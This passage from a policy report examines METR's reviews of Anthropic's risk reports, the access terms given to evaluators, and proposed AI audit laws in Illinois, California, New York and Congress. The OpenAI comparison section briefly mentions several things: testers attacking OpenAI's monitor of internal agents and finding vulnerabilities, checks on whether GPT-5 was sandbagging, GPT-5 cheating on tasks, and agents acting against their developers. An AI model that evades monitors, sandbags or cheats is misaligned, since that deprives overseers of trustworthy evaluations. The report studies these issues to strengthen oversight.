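METR's headline estimate does not by itself contradict Anthropic's public statement. METR compared Anthropic's current progress with its past progress, while Anthropic compared the speed of its research with the speed it would have without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. Suppose the company used to make one unit of progress a month and now makes two. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the company would make 1.2 units without it, so AI multiplies its progress by about 1.7. AI was already helping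 somewhat in the earlier period, which would push that figure up. Someone could therefore accept METR's estimate of 2 and still think that AI had not doubled the speed of research. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic published its estimate without the doubt it had expressed in private.

METR had criticised the same section of the previous Risk Report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Any competent reviewer would agree about the missing answer, but reviewers might well disagree about how much the survey proved.

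On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had now met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under the policy, either observed or expected acceleration is enough, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without conceding that METR was right about the July models.

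Including expected progress makes the threshold more cautious, because a company can meet it before the acceleration happens. But it also makes the threshold harder to audit. An auditor would want to know when Anthropic's staff first made the forecast. If they already expected the same acceleration in August, the company may have met its threshold then, whatever its models had done by that point.

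### Would an auditor accept the method?

The criteria were only partly fixed beforehand. Anthropic had a written threshold, but the contents list of its August report shows that the company had updated the threshold since the previous Risk Report. An auditor would need to check which wording applied on 15 July. Even with the wording settled, the reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly triple the old rate). If a policy set a limit of 2, whether the company had crossed it would depend on the choice of analysis. The developer or a standards body would have to specify the index, the baseline period and the set of models before anyone saw the results.

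A second reviewer who recalculated the growth rates from the same scores and made the same choices should get nearly the same answer, but would be less likely to reach the same overall judgement. Even within METR, according to Brinsa, "most" staff rather than all thought that progress had roughly doubled. If each reviewer wrote down an estimate before discussing it with the others, publishing the spread would show how much the result depended on who did the work.

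Anthropic also influenced the scope of the review. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. An accountant whose client did this would have to consider whether the remaining work could still support an opinion. The disclosure at least lets readers see that the check is missing.

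The terms of METR's work for Anthropic varied a great deal during the autumn. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic supplied, and three weeks later METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under similar terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight".

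| Review, 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview from Anthropic, plus ten working days of testing | Could review and edit |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September | Included ten working days of testing on five tasks | Could review and edit |
| Misalignment section, 20 October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Could redact or veto publication, but did neither |
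| Acceleration, 5 November | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

More access came with more redaction, which is not surprising, since a reviewer who has read only a finished report has little confidential information to disclose. The table also shows why a customer or regulator learns little from hearing that "METR reviewed it" unless they know the terms of the review.

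### Anthropic's new arrangements and their critics

On 15 October, while METR was still working on the acceleration assessment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It expects evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models, for example, and not to hold shares in the company they evaluate. The security non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators.

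Under these terms, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. This is a real change from the misalignment review. But Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

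The harshest critic, Gyges (2026), wrote a month earlier, when Anthropic first promised this access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants, under which living with or dating someone at the client would normally be a conflict.

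METR's November findings answer part of this criticism. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published that the company's Risk Report understated the acceleration. METR also relies on donations rather than developers' fees, and METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic dropped a planned check and removed most of the key evidence, and METR could only disclose these decisions. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

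One member of the acceleration team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work. The rules for accountants are stricter: someone considering a job with an audit client normally has to leave the audit until the talks are over. METR may find that rule hard to follow, because few people can do this work and the companies it evaluates want to hire them.

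### OpenAI as a comparison

METR has also worked inside OpenAI, in one case on a much narrower question. One employee from METR and another from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the software that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it was on or before 21 July, and published the results on 22 October. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

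This finding is easier to check than an estimate of acceleration. If an attack gets past the monitor, a second tester with the same access can repeat it, and anyone can test the repair. Such a finding could support an audit criterion such as "staff fix every serious vulnerability within 30 days and have an outsider retest it". But three weeks of attacks by two people can't show that few vulnerabilities remain.

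An earlier review of OpenAI relied more on the company's own statements. In 2025, METR tested GPT-5 before its release and used AI to read the model's reasoning. This helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though METR also found many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Accountants collect similar written statements from a client's managers, but do not accept them in place of other evidence.

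In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a new round of work. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

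The ban on removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable would be useful in any audit contract, although an assessor may struggle to prove why a company wanted a passage removed. The rule on employees is more worrying, because an engineer's remark may be the only evidence that a test never took place, and the company would be deciding whether to confirm its own failure. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that they had less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

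Developers can accept common terms for an outside review. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against those companies. METR explained that each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

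### If a developer filed one of these reviews in Illinois

None of these reviews would meet Illinois's requirements for an annual audit. An Illinois auditor must describe whether the developer substantially complied with section 10 and must assess its internal controls. METR's acceleration assessment addresses a scientific question. In its summary on Opus 5.5, METR stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. A developer that filed such a document as its annual audit would leave out most of the required contents.

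The review of the August Risk Report comes closer, because section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act was not yet in force in August 2026, but if a developer published the same sentence in 2028, an auditor could compare it with the private version and ask whether leaving out "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" misled readers. The developer would reply that its central estimate was below 2, that it wrote in good faith, and that the sentence was about the speed of research, not catastrophic risk. METR's agreement that the risk was low would help the developer. An auditor might reasonably report the omission without calling it a violation.

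METR's disclosures would suit the report Illinois requires, which must cover the method, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. METR published all three, including the declined job offer. It would probably also meet the Act's competence test more easily than an accounting firm without AI specialists.

The redactions might be lawful too. A developer may remove trade secrets from the published report if it describes and justifies each redaction as far as it can. METR's table of missing evidence is a good model for that description. But the Act gives the auditor no express right to tell readers whether a conclusion depends on the redacted parts. An auditor should therefore secure that right in the contract, as METR did. The contract should also prevent the developer from dropping a check after the work begins.

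## Who should write the standards, and how often should they change?

An auditor can negotiate rights to evidence and disclosure with one developer at a time, as METR did with Anthropic. Someone has to write the rules that apply to every auditor, but the Illinois Act doesn't assign that job to anyone. State agencies, Congress, the AI companies and a professional overseer could each write some of the rules.

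### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets California recognise organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither requires developers to get an audit. Legislators changed both bills heavily before passing them, so descriptions of earlier versions may not match the final text.

SB 813 began in 2025 as a much stronger proposal. According to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the original bill would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification.

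By July 2026, the bill no longer included that benefit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a version that would have created a seven-member commission to write two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard would have set criteria for whether a system and the company's internal controls met California law. An advanced safety standard would have covered systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, followed emerging best practices and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". For cyberattack testing, the minimum standard might require staff to run the tests the developer had promised, while the advanced standard might require safeguards that withstood skilled attackers.

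Two tiers would have made it harder for a developer to present legal compliance as proof of safety. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also argued that a standing commission could update technical rules, which would go out of date if written into a statute. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven-member commission could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists. But the Chamber says these organisations work over many years, and the Illinois audits start in 2028.

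Legislators removed the commission and both tiers in late August. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records amendments on the 24th and 26th, and the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on the 30th. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Once designated, it must summarise them in a yearly report to the agency and the legislature.

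Under this arrangement, the state doesn't have to choose one test while the science is unsettled, and the yearly reports should let outsiders compare methods. Its main weakness is that two designated organisations could examine the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions, and the developer could hire whichever organisation is more lenient. Developers also have little reason to use an IVO, because in a lawsuit over harm a qualifying audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

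California's designation could still matter in Illinois, because it would be good evidence that an auditor has the "demonstrated competence" Illinois requires. However, the California agency's deadline for publishing its criteria is the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors may have to start without the designation.

### A register instead of a rulebook

AB 1405 comes closer to the Illinois clause. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill in February 2025, it required auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted version, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires them to follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

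The last phrase addresses the trade associations' objection that nobody can follow standards that don't exist. It also lets an auditor improvise where there is no standard. The law partly compensates by requiring disclosure. A registered auditor must give the state a standard operating procedure that lists the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid. Each audit report must describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access.

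The National Telecommunications and Information Administration had recommended something similar in 2024. It wanted auditors without agreed standards to "show their work so that they too are subject to evaluation", as quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). California's version is weaker than it could be, because auditors may redact trade secrets from the procedure they file. An auditor who treated its whole testing method as a trade secret would defeat the purpose of filing it.

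The register must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. Covered audits examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 already requires large developers in California to follow their own frameworks, so an auditor who checked one developer against both states' laws would probably have to register.

To register, an auditor mostly has to supply information. The law requires the auditor's team to have the necessary skills, but the agency doesn't test those skills first. A registration number is therefore not a mark of quality, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

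### New York's bill and Virginia's study

New York's proposal would phase in requirements for who can verify AI developers' compliance. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the RAISE Act, introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) on 15 May. The bill would bring back a yearly outside check on whether a developer follows its framework. Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any verifier without a financial stake in them. From January 2029, they could use only verifiers accredited by the state office that the RAISE Act created.

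The office would have to write the accreditation rules by July 2028. It would also set the minimum contents of verifiers' reports and specify how much access verifiers get. The Illinois Act itself lists what an audit report must contain, but it entitles auditors only to "reasonably necessary" materials and leaves the details of access to negotiation. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the report's summary. The verifier would also have to identify where a framework needs "additional clarity and detail", which would expose promises too vague to check.

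Staging lets officials learn from real reports before they write rules. But the weakest verifiers would do the earliest work, and developers might expect later verifiers to copy that work. The bill is still a proposal, and its yearly check, like the Illinois audit, wouldn't cover whether a framework's danger thresholds are too high.

Virginia chose to study the question first. Its HB 797 calls for recommendations on licensing IVOs. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. The coalition advised Illinois legislators on their bill, so it isn't a neutral observer. A study costs little and doesn't commit Virginia to a policy, but it gives auditors no standard to follow in the meantime.

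If every state writes its own rules, they may conflict, and a developer could face several incompatible sets of "best practices" for one model. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, raised the risk of conflicting rules when it argued against SB 813, pointing to separate efforts in Ohio and Connecticut. States could avoid much of this problem by accepting each other's audits. SB 813 moves toward this by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for substantially similar requirements.

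### Two federal drafts

A federal regulator could set one standard for the whole country. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the draft, a federal centre would license IVOs to check whether developers complied with the law and whether their safety measures were good enough.

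Obernolte's later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is dated 22 July and separates those two jobs.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| What is the question? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
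| Who does the work? | A competent third party, with no licence required | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| How often? | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| What method? | "Generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" | The IVO's approved plan, subject to federal minimum requirements |

The bill's compliance audit closely copies the Illinois one, including its main gap. The Commerce Department would have to write minimum requirements for the adequacy assessments but not for the compliance audits, so a federal law could repeat the words "best practices" without making them clearer. The bill would improve access by giving auditors "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials and records.

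The adequacy assessment goes much further than anything in Illinois, and its criterion is very difficult to apply. Risk reduction is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both. An IVO would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. Two careful organisations could easily disagree, with no common unit for comparing the benefits and risks. The bill would in effect leave a policy decision to private assessors.

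Licensing gives the government a way to discipline IVOs. Under both the June draft and the July bill, an IVO would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous. The June draft made no exception for an IVO that had warned about the danger. The July bill adds one for an IVO that identified the failure and recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. The change is sensible, though it may tempt IVOs to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of.

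The July bill also deals well with the shortage of assessors. The largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after the department first licensed one that could take on a client. Illinois would have benefited from a similar rule. However, the July bill's compliance audits would start a year after enactment, even if there were too few auditors.

### A promise from the industry

Companies can also commit to outside checks voluntarily. Such a commitment can start quickly, and the parties can revise it without new legislation. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for outside auditors but does not define who qualifies. One company could therefore hire experienced model testers and another a small consultancy that had never examined a frontier model, and both could say they had met the commitment.

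One of the accord's critics is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells assurance. Firms like Schellman could get more work from a strict definition of a qualified auditor, so the critic has a financial interest, but the omission is clear even without the criticism.

### Who would check the auditors?

Licences and registers mostly control who enters the market. Some researchers have proposed a body that would inspect AI auditors' work, as the PCAOB does for auditors of public companies. The proposed body's inspectors would check whether the evidence in an auditor's files supported the conclusion. In the earlier example of the faulty test logs, an inspector could find that the auditor had never read the model's answers and object before anyone was harmed.

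California's system depends on complaints. Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, and it can remove an auditor from the register if the auditor has had a chance to fix the problem. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its hiring-software law and missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found. Complaints may work even less well for frontier AI, because the evidence is confidential and few outsiders will know that an audit was careless. The audited company will know more, but it has no reason to complain about a lenient auditor.

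An overseer of AI audits would have an easier job than one in accounting, at least at first, because there are only a handful of large developers and it could inspect every audit instead of a sample. It would also learn which methods catch errors by reading several audit firms' files, and could publish the lessons without naming clients. That would give later auditors better evidence of best practice than a survey of what most firms do.

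Inspectors would be hard to find because they would need the same rare skills as the auditors. Inspection would also mean that another organisation held sensitive information about dangerous capabilities, and the inspectors would need rules to inspect against. Even then, some audits would be poor, as the PCAOB's own findings show.

### Too early or too late?

Anyone who writes a standard now risks making a weak method compulsory. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly a test can become useless. If a regulator had adopted a similar test of dangerous abilities in July 2026, it would have needed to rewrite the rule by September. A detailed standard can also discourage better work, because an auditor who tries something new has to justify it, while one who meets the official requirement can cite that as a defence.

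Waiting to set standards also has drawbacks. Without common rules, each auditor decides how many tests to rerun and how much evidence is enough, and the developer can choose among auditors. Poor practices may then become "generally accepted" before anyone has examined them. A regulator who sets rules later will have to deal with firms that have already trained staff and signed contracts around their own methods.

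The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts how Anthropic changed its view on timing. In 2024 the company expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but thought it wasn't obvious what would work and that people should learn by building prototypes. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. He argued that the dangers had arrived, which is a good reason to start testing but doesn't show that the tests are ready. Anthropic would also benefit from rules that resembled what it already does.

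California's experience suggests that waiting for standards and auditors before requiring audits can prolong the wait. According to the committee, earlier versions of SB 53, SB 243, SB 503 and AB 1064 all contained audit duties, but none of those duties had become law by July 2026. Trade associations said they opposed AB 1405 partly because there were no standards or trained auditors, but requiring audits can itself create auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in 2025 that many AI auditing firms existed largely because New York City had required bias audits. Compliance with that law was low, however.

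The two sides are often talking about different rules. Auditors should read raw evidence, keep records and disclose gaps in access however model capabilities change, so rules requiring this are ready now. The tasks in a cyberattack test are not ready, or at least won't stay suitable for long. It makes sense to set the rules for auditors early and make the test tasks easy to replace.

### Rules that can change without becoming arbitrary

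A standard could have three layers, each with its own review period. The periods below are illustrations.

| Layer | Example | Possible author | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | The auditor examines original evidence and reports any limits on access | A legislature or agency | Every five years |
| Procedures | How many of the developer's tests to rerun, and what to do if the results differ | A standards body, after public comment | Every year |
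| Technical annex | Which tasks, tools and number of attempts to use | A panel of specialists | Every six months, or sooner if a test saturates |

Short review, revision and adoption periods matter because the delays add up. If a standards body reviews its tests once a year, takes six months to revise one and then gives companies a year to adopt it, a test found to be flawed the day after a review could stay in use for two and a half years.

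Reviews also need a deadline. The July version of SB 813 originally required a review at least once a year. The committee changed this to "regularly" so that the commission would not spend all its time reviewing a growing number of standards, and the final law kept that word. The concern was reasonable, but "regularly" is as hard to enforce against a state agency as against a developer. Setting different review periods for different layers would have handled the workload better. New York's bill keeps a yearly review and lists what should prompt changes, including gaps that officials discover in practice and new scientific understanding of catastrophic risk.

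Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review its rules for developers' frameworks every year, while each IVO would have to explain in its licence application how it would keep its own tests current. The people who use the tests would therefore be responsible for updating them, and they will probably notice problems first. However, an IVO's methods could change without the public discussion that a change in federal rules would normally require.

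An expiry date is a stronger way to force a review. The June draft's transparency section, which contains the duty to have a framework, would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date could work well for a technical annex, since specialists would have to defend an old test or replace it. But it is risky for the underlying duty, because a deadlock in Congress would end the duty even if everyone agreed it was useful.

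Each version of a standard needs a date and a rule for when it applies. The July version of SB 813 would have required the commission to publish when it adopted and last revised each standard. Suppose version 3 of a cyberattack annex applies until 31 August and a stricter version 4 applies from 1 September. A developer finishes its tests on 20 August and releases the model on 15 October. If the test date determines which version applies, companies will hurry to test under the easier one. If the release date determines it, a developer may have to repeat expensive work because of a short delay. A compromise would be to accept the old version for releases within 30 days of the change, but this developer would still have to test again because it released the model 44 days after the change.

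The panel should also publish its reasons for each change and run the old and new tests side by side for a while. Another drawback of frequent revision is that every new version gives companies with a stake in the rules another chance to weaken them.

### Who might capture the process?

Developers know the most about their models, so a standards body that excluded them would make mistakes, but one that relied on them might choose tests that their models already pass. SB 813 requires its working groups to include both engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but doesn't specify how many seats each gets. Competing companies may expose a rule that suits only one of them, but they share an interest in cheap audits and lenient thresholds.

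Who appoints the members also matters. The July version of SB 813 originally had the governor appoint five of the seven commissioners. Encode, an AI policy group, objected that this would give one branch of government too much influence, and the committee gave one appointment each to the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee.

Auditors can capture a standard as well. They gain from rules that make audits longer, more frequent or open only to people with their qualifications. Before the commission was dropped, the same committee replaced its seat for the president of the California Board of Accountancy, which regulates accountants, with one for a practising accountant with experience of AI assurance. This person would have known more about the work, but might also have worked for a firm that sold it.

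AB 1405 still treats accountants differently. If they follow their profession's rules, the law deems them to have met its requirements on independence and report contents. The state agency refers complaints about them to the Board of Accountancy instead of investigating further. This avoids duplicate regulation, and accountants' independence rules are stricter in some ways than the new ones. But the law's report requirements include disclosing gaps in evidence, a requirement designed for AI audits. Whether an accountant's report contains the same detail will depend on professional standards written mainly for other subjects.

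Any group of experts will have interests, so safeguards have to limit their influence. A standards body could give people who neither build nor audit frontier models a majority of votes, publish members' financial ties, and record dissenting opinions. Auditors' financial dependence on developers is harder to deal with. SB 813 and the federal bill both let the developer pay its own assessor, provided that payment doesn't depend on the result. This condition stops a developer from paying for a favourable conclusion, but the developer can still hire a different assessor the next year. Anthropic's June proposals included government or pooled funding for evaluators. If every large developer paid into a common fund and an independent body assigned the auditors, an auditor could report unfavourable findings without losing its next contract.
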